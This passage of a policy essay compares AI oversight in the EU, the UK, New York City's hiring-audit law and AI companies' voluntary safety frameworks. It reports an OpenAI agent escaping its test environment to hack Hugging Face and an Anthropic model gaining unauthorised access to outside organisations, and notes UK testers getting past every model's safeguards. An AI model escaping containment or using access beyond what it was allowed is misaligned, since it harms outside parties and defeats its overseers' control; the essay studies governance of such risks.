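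The Commission presents the Omnibus as a fix. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the aim is for companies to have standards and guidelines before the duties begin. Duties protect people only if they can be enforced, so in a country with no working authority, the Act would have given little help in August 2026 to somebody harmed by a high-risk system.

The more modest official explanation for the delay is that late standards and authorities jeopardised the duties' effective start and risked raising costs too much to justify keeping the date. Accepting later protection in return for lower costs would be a respectable trade-off if the EU had declared it. Instead, the Omnibus describes its measures as easing compliance "without reducing the level of protection" that the Act seeks. The level eventually reached may be the same, but the delay reduces protection for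 16 months unless the duties would have achieved nothing in that time.

A better way to judge whether the postponement was a retreat from the law or a repair of it is to ask if the delay was tied to finishing the standards and if people kept some protection in the meantime.

The Commission's proposal tied the delay to the standards, but the adopted law sets fixed dates. Companies have until December 2, 2027, even if the whole suite is ready early that year. If it still isn't ready by then, the duties begin without it, and the EU has the same problem it had in the summer of 2026. The proposal's outer limit would also have let the duties begin without the standards, so the link could only have shortened the delay. But companies can plan for a fixed date more easily than for one that depends on when the Commission decides that enough support exists.

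People are only partly protected until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply. The older bans still apply, as do data protection, discrimination and product safety law. But the Omnibus sets no lighter interim duties for high-risk systems, such as keeping basic documentation. A job applicant rejected by software in early 2027 can complain of discrimination, but can't rely on the Act's requirements for data quality or human oversight.

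The delay also exempts some products even after the rules start. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. Moving that date by 16 months therefore extends the exemption to products launched in those months. If one company launches a hiring system in November 2027 and a rival launches an equivalent one in January 2028, the rival must comply in full, while the first company can go on selling the same version for years without complying. This is because the Omnibus makes clear that a single unit lawfully sold before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model.

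The exemption rewards companies for launching early and then avoiding major updates, including those that would make the system safer. It may not last long in practice, because AI software changes often, but much depends on what regulators count as a "significant" change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they have not changed.

The EU could have postponed the duties and still required everything launched after August 2026 to meet them from December 2027. Companies could then have waited for the standards without gaining an exemption for what they sold in the meantime. The missing standards justify a delay fairly well but not a larger permanent exemption, which is the best evidence for calling the Omnibus a retreat.

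### The AI Office's two jobs

The AI Office has to promote AI as well as enforce the Act. Of its six units, the two for regulation and safety appear from their names to do most of the enforcement. The other four deal with research and robotics, innovation policy, uses of AI for the public good, and health. *The European AI Office*, on the EU's data portal, gave the office's mission as "To support those building Europe’s AI future."

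The AI Office's safety unit is small. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in late July. The figures may come from different dates or count different people. Both are far below the 200 that Axel Voss, another member of the Parliament, wanted for the compliance and safety units together, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Omnibus now entitles the office to "adequate resources," but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure," so its posts still depend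 on the yearly budget.

The office has a dual mandate on paper. If Carrigan's later finding holds here, the important question is whether it supports and restrains the same companies. Under the original Act, the overlap was limited. The office's programmes for spreading AI concentrate on European industry, especially smaller firms, while its strictest rules apply to the developers of the most advanced models, many of them American. A European model developer such as Mistral could benefit from the programmes and also be subject to the strictest rules.

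The Omnibus widens the overlap. It makes the AI Office the only enforcer for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The office may now also run a regulatory sandbox for those systems, where companies try out products under supervision before selling them. One official purpose of a sandbox is "facilitating and accelerating access to the Union market." The office is also responsible for the conformity assessments of any of these systems that need an outside check, though it must delegate the work to accredited bodies.

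So the office could advise a developer, oversee the certification of its product, and later investigate the same product. An official who finds a serious fault in the product may also be finding fault with colleagues. But staff who have watched a product being developed in a sandbox will know where to look for problems. Carrigan and Poole count this kind of shared information as a benefit of combining missions.

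The AI Office is less independent than the American nuclear regulator was designed to be. It is part of the Commission, which also runs the EU's plans to spread AI and proposed the Omnibus. Japan's nuclear regulator was in a similar position before Fukushima. This is a reason to watch how the AI Office treats the companies it helps, but its first enforcement steps were not obviously lenient.

### First requests and missing results

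On August 2, 2026, the office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mätzler considered the office's earlier approach very cooperative and found the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information," suggested. Providers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety, and copyright.

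In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had already volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post and urged the office to be more active.

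Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so it may not cover them. How far the exemption would help OpenAI depends on whether the models involved were already on sale. If it applies, the rules on advanced models have a gap at the stage where this danger appeared, and hiring more inspectors would not close it.

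A request for information is an early regulatory step and does not show whether companies became safer. There is some evidence of how companies responded to the Act's new transparency rules. Xinhua reported that more than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on those rules by the end of July. But signing is only a promise, and providers of older systems had until December 2 to start marking AI-generated content.

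The high-risk duties have no track record, because nobody has to comply with them until December 2027. The Omnibus calls the burden of complying with the Act "heavier than expected" but gives no figure, so it offers no way to compare the money saved with the protection postponed. The harm from the delay will also be hard to count. A job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring system in 2027 will probably not know that the system was faulty, or that the original timetable would have required its maker to check it.

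## The United Kingdom: a testing institute without legal powers

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. For the most advanced models it relies mainly on the AI Security Institute, a team of government scientists who test models with the developers' permission, often before release. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs praised the institute's expertise but pointed out that it "is not a regulator." They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or any action when the institute and a developer disagree about safety.

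### The bill that Labour promised

In November 2023 the Conservative government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. According to a Commons committee's statement on Wired-Gov, developers also agreed to submit new models to Britain's new institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Nobody could enforce the agreement. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that by May 2024 the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, and the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused.

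Other critics thought the government worried about safety too much. In 2024 a House of Lords committee complained that policy had become too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety" and might leave Britain dependent on foreign technology firms, SCL reported.

Labour, which won the election in July 2024, had promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports that Labour's bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and move the testing institute to arm's length from ministers. By December 2026 the government had not introduced the bill. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced AI bills in 2023 and 2025, but bills from individual peers rarely pass without the government's support.

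Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at Labour's 2026 conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill." He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human control, because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the lawyer John Buyers replies that Narayan overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban on training.

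Even if Narayan were right about the law, copyright law would be poorly suited to the danger. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Copyright law might keep developers from training models in Britain, but it does little to stop people there from using a model trained in California.

Within weeks the government's tone was more urgent. At the end of November, the institute's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though the directors were "highly uncertain." The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes their view that there was "no reliable evidence"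 that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham had the letter published, set up a cabinet committee on AI, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The first of his four proposed guardrails was that AI does what people want, "and we can tell when it is going wrong and step in." But according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models.

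On December 5, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for independent evaluation before release to become an established requirement, as it is for aircraft and medicines. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests. He argued that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026), and said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026).

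Reynolds was at least open about accepting weaker powers over developers in return for quicker access to their models. But this differs from the policy Labour put to voters in 2024.

### A power in the cyber bill

The government did have one bill in Parliament that touched on AI, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten security rules for essential services, such as health, energy and water, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

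On October 19 the government tabled an amendment about AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with the details left to later regulations. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) criticises the amendment as much broader, saying it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and sanction those that refuse.

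If Smith is right, the government was seeking a power to require tests two months before Reynolds argued against requiring them. The contradiction is smaller if the power would apply mostly after release, as it probably would. Smith explains that a developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model, and energy companies rarely depend on unreleased models. The MPs' report, published a month after the amendment, still lists the lack of legal powers over access and to halt deployment among ten gaps in British policy.

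Other members wanted more. *Alex Sobel's amendment* proposed a last-resort power to shut down data centres, or the AI systems they run, in an emergency. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron's proposed amendment, printed by UK Parliament, would deny an exemption, apparently the one for small firms, to any digital service that the institute judged a risk to public safety. This modest change would give such a finding some legal effect. The bill had still not become law at the end of November.

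### A department that promotes adoption

The government moved faster to promote growth. In January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan by Matt Clifford, an investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, and agreed to take forward its 50 recommendations. These included special zones for data centres and yearly reports by regulators on how they had helped AI to grow. Clifford also recommended continued support for the institute. Later that month the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), sent MPs an international report on AI safety with a letter in which he promised to "harness AI's incredible potential."

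Many British regulators also have a legal duty, in force since 2017, to consider the desirability of economic growth. The duty does not require them to put growth first, and it does not apply to the institute, which is not a regulator. It matters because the government has left the oversight of most uses of AI to these regulators. According to the Tony Blair Institute, many of them lack the resources, powers and technical expertise to do this.

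In July 2026 Narayan told MPs that "the bulk of our focus" had been on driving adoption (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). In the same session he said he was proud of negotiating for 100,000 advanced chips and of more than £28 billion of private investment in the new zones. The committee's chair noted that many of the beneficiaries were American companies. Narayan has told another committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the public will adopt only AI it trusts, and that people too often see adoption and safety as a trade-off.

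The institute describes itself as part of the technology department, for which Narayan was speaking. A department that wants American companies to invest has some reason to avoid quarrelling with them publicly over a test result. This is not quite a dual mandate, because the institute has no power to restrain anyone. But ministers could be slow to act on bad news from it. The shelved bill would have moved the institute to arm's length from the department, which would have made its warnings harder to ignore or delay.

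### What the institute can find and what it can do

Ministers renamed the institute in February 2025 and said the new name reflected the priorities it had always had. The institute deals with security risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons, attack computers or commit fraud. Its work "does not centre on freedom of speech" or on deciding what counts as bias, according to the ministers' statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025).

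The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, and a budget of £80 million a year. Metreweli contrasted that budget with annual worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion, at least 25,000 times as much. The comparison exaggerates the institute's disadvantage, since much of the £2 trillion pays for chips and buildings, but it suggests why the institute needs developers' help.

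The institute's testers give models difficult problems in biology and chemistry, set them hacking tasks, and try to break their safeguards. They could do some of this with the public version of a model. Other tests require things that only the developer can supply, such as a version with safeguards removed or unpublished details of how the safeguards work, both of which OpenAI has given the institute.

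In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had tested more than 30 advanced models and had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tried to break. This took about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Safeguards were improving, though the figures do not show how much of this was due to the institute.

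The developers provide better evidence on that point. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. Anthropic said in the same month that it had restructured some of its safeguards after British and American government testers found a general way around them. Both companies changed their safeguards, but they were describing flaws they were willing to fix, and fixing a filter costs a developer much less than postponing a launch.

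If a developer will not fix a serious danger, the institute can warn ministers and the public. It can't delay the release, and the MPs found that the government has no adequate power to delay it either. Narayan told Parliament in October that "We cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. The institute gives the government its own assessment, but managing the risks is still largely up to the company. Testing is a goal-instrument mismatch for the stated goal of managing risks, because even a perfect test would leave the decision with the developer.

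Unlike the refusals of 2023 and 2024, which came from developers, the interruption of 2026 came from the US government. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, in terms that covered British officials. The committee's chair said in July that the United States had delayed Britain's access to advanced models "in recent weeks," but did not say whether the institute's testers were among those cut off. A British law requiring access would not have helped, since Anthropic could not have obeyed it without breaking an American order.

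### Would compulsion work better?

Narayan (2026) begins his defence of the British approach, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, with the Industrial Revolution. He recalls that Parliament passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament did not create an inspectorate until 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concludes that laws need expert institutions to support them. This is a good argument for creating the institute before writing the law, but a poor one for leaving the institute without legal powers, because the Factory Act of 1833 also gave the inspectors a legal right to enter the mills.

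The other part of the defence is that developers might share less with an inspector than with a partner. They could hand over only what the law requires and withhold the unpublished details that make a test useful. They could also release models in Britain late or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Since Britain had no law on frontier models, the 7% must have other causes. The gap of four percentage points is a rough guide to how much tougher regulation delays or prevents releases, but other EU technology laws could account for some of it.

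Supporters of compulsion reply that a developer can withdraw voluntary access just when it matters most. Which system prevents more dangerous releases depends on how many dangerous models the institute sees, how often it finds the danger, and how often the developer then fixes it. As an invented example, suppose developers voluntarily submit 90% of their dangerous models, the institute finds the danger in 80% of those, and developers agree to fix 90% of what it finds. The institute then prevents about 65% of dangerous releases. Under compulsion, it sees every model and can insist on a fix, but it finds only 60% of the dangers because developers are less helpful. It therefore prevents 60% of dangerous releases, slightly fewer than under the voluntary system.

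If developers hold back the models they are most worried about and submit only 60% of the dangerous ones, the voluntary system prevents about 43%. With these numbers, it is better only while developers submit more than about 83% of their dangerous models. Ministers could learn very little from the share of all models submitted, because it could be high whether or not developers meet that threshold.

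A power to stop releases would also have limits. If Britain kept a model off its own market, a criminal in another country could still use it to attack a British hospital. Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, reports Narayan as saying that testing is not enough and that countries must build up their defences. Better defences would work against attackers a British ban could not reach. Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, quotes Metreweli's warning that "Released models cannot be recalled," which applies mainly to models that people can download. Anthropic, by contrast, switched off its own two models within hours in June. Britain would have to use its power before a downloadable model developed abroad was released, and the power would work only if the developer cared about the British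 market.

A public log of the institute's tests would settle some of this. For each major model, it would list when the institute got access, when the model was released, any serious danger the institute found, and what the developer changed. The institute could also run its standard tests on models that developers had withheld from it, once those models were on sale. If they were no more dangerous than the others, the fear that developers withhold their more dangerous models would look exaggerated.

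The EU is a natural comparison, because since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand what the institute must request. If developers give British testers more useful access to the same models, the defenders are right that compulsion reduces cooperation. The comparison would need to allow for staffing, since the AI Office's safety unit has less than half as many people as the institute has technical specialists. It would also help to know whether any developer has released a model over the institute's objections. One documented case would show that persuasion can fail. Several years without one would be weaker evidence that persuasion works, because a developer that expects a bad result can decline the test.

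## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

Britain's testers have expertise but no legal powers, whereas New York City has a binding law on hiring software, Local Law 144, enforced by an agency that admits it is not expert in AI. The law covers a small part of AI policy, but it is old enough for researchers and state auditors to have measured how employers responded.

### What employers must do

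The city council passed the law in November 2021. After two delays, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. It applies to "automated employment decision tools," meaning software that scores, classifies or recommends job applicants or employees seeking promotion.

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars an employer from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, though the employer can usually refuse. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

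The law has no purpose clause, which makes it harder to argue that it has missed its goal. New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as an effort to "combat discrimination in hiring." In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) also think reduced discrimination is the outcome that matters. If the council only wanted the public to know more about these tools, the law has a lower standard to meet.

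### A ratio with no limit

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.24/0.40 = 0.60. The tool would have to select at least 32 women to meet the federal 80% rule, under which the ratio must be at least 0.80. Auditors calculate the same ratio for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women.

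An employer whose tool scores 0.60 can post the figure and keep using the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions" after a bad result, but adds that other laws against discrimination still apply.

Those other laws make the case less clear-cut. Publishing the ratio could reduce discrimination if applicants avoid the employer, a regulator investigates, or a rejected applicant sues. Employers might then demand fairer software from their suppliers. The law could therefore reach its goal only if employers publish the ratio and applicants or regulators act on it.

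An employer with a bad ratio has a good reason to hide it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and suggest that lawyers may consider a discrimination suit the greater danger. The federal settlement they cite, over software that rejected older applicants, cost $365,000, less than the maximum fine, but that fine will deter few employers if the city seldom imposes it. The result is close to an instrument conflict, because the laws against discrimination discourage employers from obeying the disclosure law. A promise not to use published ratios against employers would remove the conflict, but it would also protect the employers with the worst ratios.

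The threat of federal enforcement may be fading. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) notes that a 2025 executive order put the legal theory behind the 0.80 guideline under scrutiny. Employers who no longer fear federal regulators have less reason to hide a bad ratio, but also less reason to improve it.

### How an employer can rule itself out

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rule, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, limits this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

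Suppose two companies buy the same hiring software. One gives the software's score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and gives experience and test results 30% each. The other gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each. Only the first company needs an audit, even if the software treats women equally badly at both. Few recruiters use explicit weights, so an employer can often choose whichever description of its process keeps it outside the law. The employer does not have to file its reasoning with anyone, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that reasoning.

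The company that made the software knows most about how it works but has no duties under the law. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found industry lobbying had shaped the definition of a covered tool.

### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested what a determined applicant could find. They started with employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates, then added the country's top 100 internship providers and the employers from a pilot search. They removed companies far from New York, which left 511, and drew 391 of these at random. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed, which turned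 up two more audits.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The 5% rate of posted audits may be too high for employers in general, because the pilot search had already found audits at 14 employers. If all 14 were among the 511, a random draw of 391 would have included about 11 of them. The sample also leans towards professional jobs.

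It is possible that none of the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer might use no such tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might have sent its notices by email, or posted its audit somewhere the students didn't look. It might also never have heard of the law, or have paid for an audit and withheld it. An outside investigator can't tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," meaning that a missing audit is not evidence of a breach unless the investigator knows whether the law applies.

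The employers' survey replies were largely inconclusive. Of the 26 employers that completed the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. A smaller change would require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. Some statements would be false, but the city would have filings to check.

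### What the audits can miss

The 18 employers had posted 13 distinct reports, containing 386 impact ratios. Only nine were below the 0.80 guideline. (That puts 98% at or above it, although the study gives 96%.) Wright and colleagues suspect that employers withheld the bad results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results.

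The interviews are better evidence of this than the ratios. The reports contained about 30 ratios each, so if nine low ones were scattered among them at random, about half the reports would have at least one. Gerchick and colleagues later collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% had at least one ratio below 0.80. Many employers evidently do publish low ratios, even if others withhold theirs.

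A good ratio may also be unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.90, and rejects 50 more applicants who did not give their sex. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be (36/150)/0.40 = 0.60. When Gerchick and colleagues made similarly extreme assumptions about the audits that reported how much data was missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

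For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women do, for a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and these are 15 men and five women, then 15% of the men and 5% of the women get interviews, for a ratio of 0.33. This is a mismatch between goal and instrument, because an auditor who follows the rule exactly would still miss this disparity.

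An employer can also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, even if they were hiring for different jobs. Bommasani and colleagues studied 4 million applications screened by pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, well above the usual 0.80 threshold for adverse impact. But when the researchers examined positions separately, about 11% of those with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.80 for Black applicants. Those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. A pooled audit can therefore conceal disparities in individual positions. The data end in 2022, before enforcement began, so they can't show whether the law has helped.

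If an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use test data, and the city sets no requirements for that data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores tend to be similar across groups, however biased the real tool is.

### The Comptroller checks the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the law's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called the city's system "ineffective." The city had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

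These involved the quality and data of the audits, the independence of the auditors, and how companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits and so gains from stricter enforcement. Some companies may have had several of the 17. All 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published an audit, so the comparison shows how carefully the city checked but doesn't cover employers that posted no audit.

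The city mostly waited for complaints, and its system for receiving them worked poorly. Of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to 311, the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, puts this at nine of 12 calls and reports that the department received only two complaints in two years.

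Better call handling may not produce many more complaints. The department asks complainants to name the tool and explain the suspected violation, but if an employer breaks the law by giving no notice, applicants will often not know that it used a tool.

The department could instead look for violations itself, although its power to do so is disputed. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller found that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. Each view has some support in the law, which lets the city's lawyers go to court over a violation without first receiving a complaint but includes no power to inspect an employer's software.

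Part of the trouble was a lack of resources rather than a mismatch between goal and instrument. In June 2025 the commissioner at the time told the council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). But the Comptroller found that the department had not consulted the city's technology office about possible violations or used its own enforcement workbook.

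The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is not very reassuring because such non-compliance would leave little evidence under this law. The department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

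Enforcement may become tougher under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that algorithmic decision-making was an early priority of the new commissioner, Sam Levine, and advises companies to list their hiring tools. The duties have stayed much the same. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but does not amend the 2021 law.

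### Disclosure as a first step

There is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, because the council could not easily have chosen a sensible limit for the ratio in 2021, when hardly anyone outside the industry had seen these figures. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think it could do the most good by making employers stop, measure what their tools do, and ask whether they need them. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had avoided the tools altogether, even without enforcement. Other legislators can also learn from the law's failures. "We now know more of the failure points," said Jacob Metcalf, one of Wright's co-authors, in an interview quoted in NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

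But a first step should lead to a second, and the council has not set a limit on the impact ratio in the five years since it passed the law. An employer that gives up its software does not necessarily reduce harm to applicants, because the recruiters who take over may be more biased than the software or less. The law does not require anyone to publish the recruiters' impact ratios.

Nobody appears to have measured the law's effect on hiring discrimination. The published audits are a poor source for this because researchers don't know which employers use the tools, and the city keeps no public archive. Some employers replace last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of them.

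An experiment could avoid these problems. Bommasani and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021, varying details such as the applicant's race. Researchers could repeat this in New York and in cities without such a law, then compare how much the results had changed. This would measure discrimination directly, regardless of what employers had posted. Both rounds would need to include many New York jobs, and the method would be hard to extend to tools like pymetrics's because a fictitious applicant can't play the games.

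## AI companies' safety commitments under competition

New York passed a law, but for the most capable AI models, the American and British governments have relied mostly on companies' promises. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls these promises the "actually operative governance mechanism" for such systems. Companies can make promises easily, and whether those promises do any good depends on what the companies do once a competitor makes them hard to keep.

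### Eight promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have testers attack their models, share information about dangers, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and protect their unreleased model weights. The commitments were to last until regulations covering the same issues took effect. Nobody cancelled them when President Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI.

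Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using their original wording, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The three indicators covered cybersecurity, insider threats, and limits on staff access, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on all three.

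These scores measure disclosure, however, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything to the public. A company may guard its weights well and have a sensible reason not to describe how. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so the promise hardly applied to them. A high score is ambiguous too, because a company might have tested its models even without the promise. Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the White House, which created no way to monitor the promises. They suggest that companies should publish a report six months after making such commitments, explaining what they did to meet each one and which of those steps they would not otherwise have taken.

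### How a safety framework leads to a release decision

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish more detailed policies, called frontier safety frameworks, and 12 of them had done so by December 2025. A framework sets out how a company will keep the catastrophic risks of its models at an acceptable level. The company names some dangerous abilities, such as helping people to make biological weapons, sets a threshold for each, and tests its models against the thresholds. If a model crosses one, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it, or sometimes before developing it further. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts ability thresholds in nine frameworks and security for model weights in 11.

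OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical, for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The framework requires extra safeguards at that level even during development.

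At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders make the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. A board committee can reverse their decision. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made this decision. In both companies, the people who decide whether a danger justifies a delay are also responsible for the business that would lose money from the delay.

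### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

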